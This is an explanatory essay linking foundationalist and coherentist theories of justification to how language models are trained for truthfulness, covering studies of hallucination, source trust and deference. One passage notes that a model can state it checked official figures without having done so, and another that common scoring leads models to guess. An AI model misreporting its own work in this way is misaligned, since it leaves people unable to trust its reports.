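# Coherence or foundations: what theories of justification say about truthfulness in language models

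## What do foundationalists and coherentists disagree about, and how does it bear on language models?

Foundationalism and coherentism are rival theories of epistemic justification, or what makes it reasonable to hold a belief as true. Foundationalists hold that justified beliefs ultimately rest on basic beliefs, which are not justified by other beliefs. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that support one another. The problem behind the dispute goes back at least to Aristotle. Philosophers of science took it up again in the 1930s, and the most detailed versions of both theories date from the 1970s and 1980s.

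The disagreement between foundationalists and coherentists bears on how developers try to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, say true things. A developer can train a model against an outside authority, such as answers that experts have checked, a set of trusted documents, or a program that verifies proofs. Or the developer can look at how the model's own outputs fit together, for instance whether it gives the same answer to the same question worded two ways. The first approach looks much like foundationalism and the second like coherentism. Philosophers have spent decades working out how each theory fails, and several of those failures also apply to language models.

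### The regress of reasons

Most beliefs depend on other beliefs for their justification. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, someone believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because she believes that today is Tuesday and that Wednesday follows Tuesday. Those two beliefs need justification too, because an unjustified belief can't justify another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with a speaker who predicts that Fred will soon die because he has cancer, then admits that the cancer is only a hunch, which leaves the prediction unjustified. But if every supporting belief needs a further belief to support it, the demand for reasons never ends, which is known as the regress problem.

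An early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets the problem out as a sceptical argument, roughly as follows:

1. Behind any justified belief there is a chain of reasons that runs on forever, stops somewhere, or goes in a circle.
2. An endless chain cannot justify anything.
3. Any stopping point is arbitrary, so nothing that hangs from it has any justification.
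4. A circle cannot justify anything.

It follows that nobody has a justified belief about anything. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject a premise, and the schools differ over which. Infinitists reject the second. Foundationalists reject the third because they think some stopping points are good ones. A simple coherentist would reject the fourth, but hardly anyone defends that position. The influential coherentists reject the first, because they deny that justification travels along chains at all.

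Infinitism has few defenders, of whom Peter Klein is the best known. Critics usually object that finite people cannot finish an infinite argument. Klein replies that they don't need to. People already have endlessly many justified beliefs in some sense (2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on), and it may be enough that a further reason is always available. The view has no obvious counterpart in the training of a language model, where every chain of data stops somewhere.

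Foundationalists have traditionally argued that there must be basic beliefs because the alternatives fail. This argument depends on ruling out every alternative and on assuming that justification is possible. The philosopher James Pryor prefers to argue from examples. A person with a headache seems entitled to believe that she has one, and it is hard to say what other belief she could be inferring it from. This is good evidence that some beliefs are basic, but it doesn't show that all other beliefs depend on them.

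### Strong and moderate foundations

Strong foundationalists follow Descartes in wanting foundations that cannot fail. They require a basic belief to be infallible (it cannot be false), indubitable (nobody can doubt it) or incorrigible (no later information can undermine it). The twentieth-century American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued for this requirement. A claim that is merely probable is acceptable only given some further information, and if that information is also merely probable, it needs support in turn. Lewis thought that none of these claims is justified unless the series ends in a certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* illustrates the intuition with a conspiracy theorist who can defend every link in his reasoning. Each step may be plausible, but the chance of error grows with the length of the chain, so nobody should believe the conclusion.

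But few beliefs are certain, and those few aren't about the outside world. "I exist" is certain, and "something looks red to me" may be. No one has managed to get from these to conclusions about tables, yesterday's weather or the age of the universe. The phenomenalists tried hardest, by attempting to translate each statement about physical objects into a complicated statement about sensations, but they never succeeded. Even beliefs about one's own sensations can be wrong. David Armstrong pointed out that when an intense pain fades slowly, there can be a moment when the sufferer still believes he is in pain but no longer is.

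Moderate foundationalism, usually called "modest" in the literature, still rests other beliefs on basic ones but doesn't require the basic beliefs to be certain. Around 1975, William Alston and others observed that a basic belief needs only enough justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. It can be fallible and open to revision. A grandmother who looks at her hands is justified in believing that she has hands, even though a very convincing prosthesis would fool her. Alston also distinguished being justified from being able to show that one is. The grandmother may have no argument to offer, though many critics of foundationalism had implicitly demanded one. A still weaker version gives basic beliefs a little initial justification, too little for knowledge, and relies on mutual support among beliefs for the rest. This version is difficult to distinguish from a cautious coherentism.

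The standing objection to all of these positions is that they let justification stop at an arbitrary point. Suppose a person believes that a disk is red because it looks red, and has no further reason. A white disk under a red lamp would look the same, so critics ask why she may stop at a belief that could so easily be mistaken. The usual reply is that a basic belief must have some feature that makes it likely to be true, but the believer need not know about that feature. Critics such as Klein respond that if she doesn't know her belief has the feature, stopping there is still arbitrary from her perspective.

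Laurence BonJour, for years the leading coherentist, made the same demand in his argument against foundationalism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He argued that whatever feature makes a belief basic, the believer must have reason to think both that her belief has the feature and that beliefs with it tend to be true. Those reasons are further beliefs, so the original belief isn't basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument, if it refutes foundationalism, also refutes coherentism. If a belief is justified by its coherence with her other beliefs, the believer needs reasons to think that her beliefs cohere and that coherent beliefs tend to be true.

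In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, lectures he gave in 1956, Wilfrid Sellars attacked a deeper assumption, that experience simply gives people facts. He called this the Myth of the Given. His example is the report "This is green". To express knowledge, the report has to be a reliable sign that something green is present, and the speaker has to know that it is. She therefore needs some general knowledge, about lighting and about her own reliability, before any of her observations can count as knowledge. Sellars still allowed that knowledge has a foundation in some sense. He thought that observation reports support general claims in one respect and that general claims support the reports in another. On his account, science is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

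BonJour turned this into a dilemma. If an experience presents the world as being a certain way, it may mislead, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does by making two equal lines look unequal, so a person needs some reason to trust it. If it does not, like a smell that indicates nothing about its source, it gives no reason to believe one thing over another. Pryor and Michael Huemer have developed what is probably the best reply. They accept that experience can mislead but deny that a person therefore needs a separate reason to trust it. On their view, if there seems to be a mug on the desk, a person has a reason to believe there is one until they have grounds for doubt.

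That reply successfully defends at least moderate foundationalism, but it does not refute Sellars's observation about reliability, which applies almost unchanged to training data. A label in a dataset is worth deferring to only if someone knows roughly who wrote it and how often such people are right, which they can learn only through other observations.

### Neurath's ship and BonJour's system

In 1932 two members of the Vienna Circle gave opposing accounts of scientific knowledge. Moritz Schlick held that it rests on a special class of statements that people can verify without relying on other statements. Otto Neurath compared it to a ship at sea, whose sailors can replace any rotten plank but have to stand on the other planks while they do it, and can never bring the ship into dry dock. W. V. Quine later described knowledge as a web of belief, in which observations bear on a hypothesis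 only together with a larger theory.

Pictures like these illustrate what coherentists reject, and BonJour's 1985 book supplied a theory to go with them. BonJour held that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of belief, which are justified when they are coherent enough. A single belief is justified secondarily, through its place in such a system. If BonJour is right, the regress never starts, because nobody needs to have justified one belief before using it to support the next.

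An obvious objection to coherentism is that it is still circular reasoning, only with more beliefs in the circle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this objection some weight, since the beliefs in the system still support one another in a loop. Coherentists can fairly reply that insisting circles never justify beliefs comes close to assuming that mutual support never does, which is the point in dispute. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) likens coherent beliefs to the poles of a tepee, each of which helps to keep the others up.

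Coherence also requires more than consistency, which is only the absence of contradiction. "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" are consistent, but none of them supports the others. "Moe is wincing", "Moe is squealing", "Moe is yelling that it hurts" and "Moe is in pain" do cohere, because the last explains the rest, even though none of them follows logically from the other three. BonJour listed five things that affect how coherent a system of beliefs is. It must be logically consistent. It should also be consistent in its probabilities, so that someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim is 10 percent sure of its denial. Many strong inferential links between its beliefs make it more coherent. It is less coherent if it divides into parts with few links between them, and each anomaly it leaves unexplained also reduces its coherence.

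BonJour gave no rule for combining the five criteria, as the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out. If one system has both more links and more anomalies than another, the list does not settle which is more coherent. Size complicates the comparison further, because a large system has more possible links than a small one. This is an awkward gap in the theory, and a developer who wants to reward a model for coherence has to fill it, because the reward requires a number. The easiest thing to score is agreement or freedom from contradiction, which is much less than BonJour meant by coherence.

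### Coherent and cut off

The most serious objection to coherentism, the isolation objection, is that a system of beliefs can be fully coherent and yet cut off from the world. BonJour stated it as clearly as any of his critics. If coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, a person's beliefs could be coherent while "utterly out of contact with the world" they purport to describe. In one standard example, a mountaineer has beliefs that fit her surroundings perfectly. Her beliefs are then frozen, and she is taken to an opera house. She hears *La Bohème* but still believes she is on a rock face, and her beliefs are exactly as coherent as before.

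A related objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, someone could in principle construct another, just as coherent, that contradicts it. A carefully plotted novel, for example, is coherent. If coherence were enough for justification, all of these systems would be justified, though at most one can be wholly true.

These objections depend on distinguishing coherentism about justification, a theory of when it is reasonable to believe something, from the coherence theory of truth, a theory of what truth is. The coherence theory of truth has a much worse reputation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces", but that does not make it true of anybody. If truth were only coherence, a perfectly coherent system could not be false, and the isolation objection would fail. Modern coherentists mostly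 accept that truth depends on how the world is, so they need to explain why coherent beliefs would be likely to match it.

BonJour's explanation began with what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which arise without inference or choice, as when someone glances at a desk and finds herself believing that there is a book on it. Such a belief can be justified by two other beliefs in the system, that it arose spontaneously and that spontaneous beliefs of this kind are usually true. BonJour added an Observation Requirement that any system containing justified beliefs about the world must include the belief that a reasonable variety of its spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true. This was supposed to let observation influence which beliefs are justified without making any belief basic.

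An evident weakness was that a fictional system could include the claim that it has spontaneous beliefs and that they are reliable. BonJour answered that a system counts only if people actually hold and use it, and that an invented one would soon fail in use because the observations it predicts would not occur. BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, conceded that this answer does not work. To find out whether the predicted observations occur, a person has to be directly aware of which beliefs she has and how they arose. A coherentist is not entitled to that awareness, because it would be a source of justification outside the web of beliefs. The coherentist can check only whether the belief "my predicted observations occurred" coheres with the rest, and that belief would also cohere with the rest of a well-constructed fiction.

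Others had already seen the problem. *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992) argued that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous. On one reading it is compatible with coherentism but doesn't guarantee any input from the world. On the other it guarantees that input but is no longer coherentist. BonJour came to agree that the problem could not be fixed, and later defended a foundationalism based on direct awareness of one's own experience. He still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component.

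The episode is relevant whenever a language model describes how it reached an answer. A sentence such as "I checked this against the official figures" is also model output, and it can cohere with everything else the model has written whether or not the model checked anything.

Coherentists have a better reply than BonJour's. They can require beliefs to cohere with experiences as well as with each other, as the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends. The mountaineer's beliefs would then have to fit what she sees and hears, and at the opera they would not fit. To remain coherentists, they have to add that an experience justifies nothing by itself and contributes only as part of the whole system. This position is consistent, but it concedes the isolation objection's point that justification depends on something other than belief.

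### Foundherentism and the narrowing of the dispute

Susan Haack, a British philosopher, took that concession as her starting point. In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) she proposed foundherentism, the view that justification needs both experience and mutual support among beliefs. She compares justification to solving a crossword, where the clues stand for the evidence of experience and the crossing entries stand for a person's other beliefs. How confident a solver should be of an entry depends partly on how well it answers its clue, whether it fits the letters already in place, and how sure she is of the entries that supplied those letters. The entries therefore depend on one another, but nobody regards this as vicious circularity.

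Haack reached this position by arguing against moderate foundationalism. If experience justifies basic beliefs only weakly, they could benefit from extra support, and if the beliefs built on them can support one another, those beliefs have support to give. A foundationalist who grants both points seems to have no good reason to insist that support runs only from basic beliefs to derived ones. BonJour found the argument inconclusive, because the derived beliefs may only be passing along support they drew from other basic beliefs. He called Haack's general approach extremely promising, but complained that she settles the hardest question by stipulation. She treats experiences as causes of belief, without propositional content of their own, and then assigns each one a sentence to represent what it is evidence for. She does not explain how a raw experience comes to favour that sentence over another,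 which is the problem Sellars had raised.

Haack welcomed BonJour's admission that coherentism cannot allow for the relevance of experience. Philosophers still disagree about how to classify her own theory, foundherentism. Tramel (2007), in *Haack's foundherentism is a foundationalism*, concludes that it is a form of foundationalism. Christias (2015), in *A Critical Examination of BonJour's, Haack's, and Dancy's Theory of Empirical Justification*, argues that it fails, as do both of BonJour's theories.

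Foundationalism and coherentism converge in ways that matter more to anyone building a system than how a given theory is classified. Most of the influential coherentists give a special place to beliefs close to experience. Paul Thagard, for example, treats coherence as a computational problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, but one of his principles gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theories like this are better described as weak foundationalism. Moderate foundationalists, meanwhile, accept that coherence can strengthen justification that comes from experience. The two sides still disagree about whether agreement among sources with no initial credibility can create justification, a question that philosophers have since put in terms of probability.

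### How developers train a language model

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In retrieval, which happens mainly when the model is in use, a search system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model can draw on them in its answer.

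At each of these stages, a developer may train or instruct a model to defer to certain inputs, called privileged sources. Examples include verified labels (answers that someone has checked), chosen documents, and the verdicts of a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal mathematical proof.

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes, so only honesty requires the speaker to have beliefs. A guide who sincerely tells visitors that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is honest, but what she says is false. A liar who has his facts wrong may tell the truth by accident.

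One way to apply these theories to language models is descriptive, asking whether a model's claims are justified and whether their justification has the structure that foundationalists or coherentists describe. It is uncertain whether the theories apply in this way. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises two doubts about holding models to standards of coherence. The first is that the text they are trained on, from the internet and other sources, is generally incoherent, so a model that learns it faithfully should not be expected to be coherent. The second is that the probabilities inside a model are not probabilities that a given claim is true, so they do not measure how strongly the model believes anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) instead treats some degree of coherence as a condition for crediting a model with beliefs at all. If a method for reading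 beliefs out of a model gave very different results for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", there would be little reason to call what it had found a belief.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies foundationalism and coherentism directly to artificial reasoning and finds neither sufficient. A system that can observe little of what it is reasoning about may give a coherent but ungrounded account, which is the isolation objection. When a system can observe a great deal, its account may be well grounded, but its actions can still fail because they are not properly based on that account. The classical debate does not address this second failure because it concerns what supports a belief, not what the believer then does.

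The other way to use the philosophy is as a guide to design, which does not require models to have beliefs. A developer can test whether scoring answers against checked labels produces more true statements than scoring them for agreement. The philosophical objections still apply. A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself could learn a consistent set of falsehoods, and one trained to defer to a source will tend to repeat that source's mistakes.

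The comparison is imperfect because a basic belief doesn't depend on other beliefs for its justification, while a verified label depends heavily on the beliefs of whoever verified it. The label is basic only relative to the training process, which uses it without further checking. According to *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, BonJour observed that everyday justification soon reaches premises that everyone present accepts, and that these work rather like basic beliefs in that setting without being basic in any deeper sense. The labels, documents and checkers in the table below are foundations only in this local sense.

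| In the theory of justification | In the training and use of a model | The objection that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Basic beliefs | Verified labels, chosen documents, the verdicts of a proof checker | Arbitrariness: why stop at this source? |
| Coherence | Agreement among the model's outputs | Isolation: the outputs may agree and be false |
| Rival coherent systems | Two sets of answers, each consistent, that contradict each other | Consistency alone cannot choose between them |
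| Clue and crossing entries (foundherentism) | Scoring an answer against a source and against the model's other answers | How much should each count when they conflict? |

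## Does learning to predict text favour what is true or what is consistent?

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training then makes the words that actually came next more probable by lowering the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each of those words. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if half the pages about a battle give the wrong year, the model minimises its loss by giving the wrong year half the probability.

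True claims may still be easier to predict. People who write independently about the year of a battle tend to agree when they are right, but they can be wrong in many different ways. The true year is therefore usually the most common answer, and models recall common claims best. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this link appears early in pretraining. True claims may also be easier to predict when they follow a rule. A model that learns one correct rule of arithmetic can use it to predict any number of answers, but it has to memorise unrelated mistakes one at a time.

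Both advantages depend on errors differing from one another. A popular misconception is also a common answer, and a false rule can be as simple as a true one. If truth's advantage comes from these sources, prediction should favour truth over random mistakes but not over mistakes that agree with one another.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one set of training texts the errors were random, so the incorrect solution to this problem might end in 2x + 11 and the next might go wrong in some other way. In another set the errors followed a false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, wherever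 it applied. Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in both sets, so frequency alone could not lead the model to favour either.

The usual way to test such a model is to show it the correct solution and one incorrect solution and see which it finds more probable. This test is biased when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model copies the training frequencies, giving the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any one wrong answer, although the model doesn't favour correct answers. Krestnikov instead calculates the aggregate share, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of the correct answer and every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. For a model that copies the training frequencies, the aggregate share is exactly 50%.

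In models with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the systematic false rule. The second figure is below 50% because the false solutions are slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave 59.4% and 50.1%. The advantage over random errors is modest, and much smaller than the usual test suggests. On that test, the models with the 59.0% share preferred the correct answer in 87.4% of pairs.

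Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models gave them less weight than their frequency would predict. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, but the models gave it 36.1%. When the errors followed a systematic false rule, the models favoured the more frequent answer. Models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

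In the current version of the paper, from November 2026, Krestnikov withdraws three stronger claims made in the first version. The first was that models favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated. In an experiment meant to show this, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from two to ten. The models then preferred the correct answer in 90% of pairs, up from 79%, but its aggregate share fell from 48% to 39%. The apparent improvement came from dividing the same probability among more wrong answers. The second claim was that correct answers do worse than chance against systematic errors, but solution length caused that result. The third was that the advantage over random errors exists at every model size. It appears only at 86 million parameters on the main corpus, but from 12 million on the second. The measure also reads low for very small models, even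 those trained only on correct solutions, so it could miss a slight advantage there.

After these withdrawals, the paper has no explanation for the effect that is backed by measurements. Krestnikov had proposed that models favour whatever they can compress into the simplest rules, but now treats this as motivation for the experiments rather than a result.

A later experiment suggests that a model's preference for the correct answer depends on whether it can predict the error. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed only the method of choosing one for the training text. In the learnable-selector condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed offsets produced the error, a pattern that a model can learn. The table gives the correct answer's aggregate share, in percent, for models of increasing size.

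| Errors in the training text | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One systematic false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Chosen by one digit of the problem | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

When the error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6% to 49.2%. When it depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned, the share rose to 53% to 56%, about the same as for random errors.

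The figures in the bottom row do not show that these models prefer falsehood. When only the correct answer and the wrong answer that followed from the pattern are compared, the 474-million-parameter models still gave the correct one 65% of the probability. The low aggregate share could mean that the models had moved towards the false system, or that the false examples had left them less sure of the arithmetic. The data Krestnikov kept are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

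The finding that systematic falsehood does as well as truth had one exception. In a separate series of experiments, the correct answer beat the simplest false rule at all four model sizes tested, with a 55.6% share at 86 million parameters. The false rule corrupts a single step and leaves the rest of the derivation correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the result.

In another experiment, Krestnikov added steps that check an answer using another area of mathematics, so that the false rule had to fit with more of the training text. The 86-million-parameter models then preferred the correct answer in 60.5% of pairs, against 51.4% without the checks. A coherentist would welcome this result, but the experiment used only the pair test, which has overstated other effects, so it needs repeating with the aggregate share. If the result holds up, it would be evidence that links between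 different subjects give truth an advantage. BonJour counted such links towards coherence, and a false rule confined to one kind of problem lacks them.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, by replacing the names of people, places and other things in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each name always had the same replacement, models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so here too they did not favour truth over consistent falsehood. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but we can learn little from this, because a paragraph has so many possible false versions that a model copying frequencies would prefer the true one in nearly every pair. Paragraphs with only one name to replace had the same problem, since each still had about 2,800 possible false versions. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct version less than 6% of the total probability.

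These experiments don't measure how much falsehood a production model absorbs. Krestnikov makes no claims about such models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text, where true and false versions of a claim rarely appear in equal numbers. The advantage over random errors may also depend on a model's architecture, since it almost disappeared in a 413-million-parameter model of an older design. But the experiments are a concrete example of the isolation objection. A false rule can be consistent across thousands of examples, and training a model to predict them does not discourage it from learning the rule. The same could hold for false web pages planted to agree with one another.

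### Facts that nothing else supports

A model can learn the true answer when it appears often in the training text or follows from a rule, but many facts do neither. For example, a stranger's birthday may appear in only one obituary, and nothing else about the person makes one date more likely than another.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that facts like these force a well-trained predictor to make errors, even if its training text contains none. They start from the observation that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a test of validity, if one accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely produced errors would therefore make a good test, and where no good test is possible, the model must produce errors. In its simplest form the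 result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the test is wrong on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might produce. For birthdays, the ratio of |V| to |E| is small, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says the chance is 70%. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

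For facts that follow no pattern, the size of this floor depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to use such single appearances to estimate how much is missing from a sample. If a fifth of the birds that a naturalist records belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, roughly 20% of birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays are missing from it.

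The exact theorem subtracts some small corrections. With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the proportion of training examples whose fact appears only once and N is the number of examples. For birthdays, with s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

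The theorem doesn't depend on the model's design, but its scope is limited. Kalai and Vempala (2023) presented an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and noted that it gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data, or on systematic facts such as those of arithmetic. An invented reference to a well-known book therefore needs another explanation.

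A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can't work it out from consistency with other facts, because all 365 dates fit equally well with everything else it has learned. This is a small instance of the problem of rival coherent systems, and the right date has to come from a record of it. Comparing a model's answers can still show that it doesn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

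A model can also avoid the error by saying "I don't know", which the theorem doesn't rule out. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines all others never gives a wrong answer, but it is a poor predictor of text. Training after pretraining can therefore reduce errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues think it has not reduced them further partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

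"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Without such a penalty, training against verified answers, the method that most resembles foundationalism, can teach a model to guess when it is unsure, even if every label is correct.

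### Do models learn which sources to trust?

A person who finds two different birth dates for a stranger might believe an obituary over a gossip column. A model could also benefit from giving more weight to some sources than others during pretraining, if reliable claims tend to come from the same sources.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) calculated how much recognising correct claims helps a model predict text in a simple case. Each training example contains two claims, which are either both correct, with probability ρ, or both random. A model that can tell whether the first claim is correct can better predict the second. If there are very many possible wrong answers, this lowers its prediction loss by −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per example, which is one bit if half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits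 if 99% are. Even the smaller reduction affected training. A small transformer trained on examples of which 99% were correct memorised the facts within about 1,000 steps, and after about 7,500 it had developed an internal signal that separated true claims from false ones.

They found signs of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a model Meta released in 2024. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to the correct ending of the next sentence was about a fifth of what it was after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 articles, pairs of events labelled "certain-false" came from the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that the text presents as not having happened, and an article can report those accurately.

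Ravfogel and colleagues also define the true answer in their small models as the one that appears most often in training, so the signal they found may track what most of the training text says. This matters for any method that looks for truth inside a pretrained model.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to trust a particular source. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about them. The training data also included statements about whom each alias stood for, labelled with one of two random strings that served as the name of a source. The first source's statements always agreed with the questions and answers, and the second's never did. They then trained the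 model on new statements from both sources about new aliases, without questions to check them against. The model learned more from the source that had been reliable.

The strength of this effect depended on the source's record. The model treated the two sources alike when both were right half the time. When the better source was right 95% of the time, the model followed it even where its statements conflicted with the questions and answers. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, though it was small. When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on statements from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable source, which remains unexplained.

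Real models also have preferences among sources after pretraining. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. When a newspaper-style biography and a novel-style biography conflicted on a fact, the model favoured the newspaper version 63.9% of the time. It favoured newspapers over social media 60.7% of the time, and good spelling over bad 59.5% of the time. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports.

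To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed some biographies to invented newspapers. For some of the people described, they added biographies that agreed with one group of newspapers nine times as often as with the other. The model came to favour that group even on people about whom there was no other evidence. When the added biographies agreed with both groups equally often, it favoured neither. Li and colleagues could also change the preferences the model had started with. Its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when other texts agreed with both equally often, and reversed when they mostly agreed with the novels.

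These experiments used invented data and fine-tuning, so they don't prove that pretraining works in the same way. But they suggest that models give more weight to a source when it agrees with most of the other text. A source's weight would then depend on other text, much as Sellars thought that observation reports depend on other knowledge, so the source would not be an independent foundation. A model would also give less weight to a source that correctly contradicted a widespread error.

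Later work labelled sources during pretraining, mostly to make training more efficient. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on a mixture in which seven-eighths of the text was junk, meaning biographies that each appeared too rarely to learn. The models stored as little as a twentieth of the useful knowledge they stored without the junk. Adding a marker to the start of every useful text raised this to about a half, and also tripling the exposure to the useful text eliminated the loss. The marker identified text that was repeated often enough to be worth learning, not text that was true, since all the biographies were fictional.

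*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's real web address at the start of its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out so that the finished model would work without them. Starting a prompt with wikipedia.org made toxic output several times less likely. Starting it with factquizmaster.com, a made-up address, raised scores on a test of common-sense questions by six percentage points. The model had evidently learned something about what to expect from an address with such a name. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses help mainly by showing which pages come from the same source.

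Two later studies compared different kinds of label. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that models trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) performed as well as models trained normally on 100 billion, while labels for topic or quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found the same reduction with quality scores, provided they were fine-grained. Combining addresses and scores gave no further reduction. Labels seem to help when they distinguish finely between documents, but these studies measured general performance and did not test whether the models learned fewer falsehoods.

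Trained models can judge the reliability of sources to some extent. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets' reliability. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They also tended to rate reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and unreliable centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable.

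Language models make less use of what they know about a source's reliability than one might hope. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate the reliability of a source before responding to a claim from it. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an outside standard. How much they changed their minds correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the outside standard. So the models partly followed their own ratings, and one problem was that those ratings were often wrong. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking reliability into account.

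An unreliable source can influence a model even when the model is told to ignore it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise a topic from two documents, one from a reliable source such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and one from Reddit, and to ignore the unreliable one. The Reddit material still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by four models then in wide use (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3).

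A claim of authority alone can also change a model's answer. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions together with a statement that some source had chosen one of the wrong options. On questions that a model had answered correctly without the statement, it switched to that option 41.1% of the time when the source was an "expert" and 12.5% when it was the "majority". The models had no evidence that the expert existed or was right, though deferring to experts is often reasonable and a correct first answer may have been a guess.

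## Does a language model have justified beliefs, and how does it defend them?

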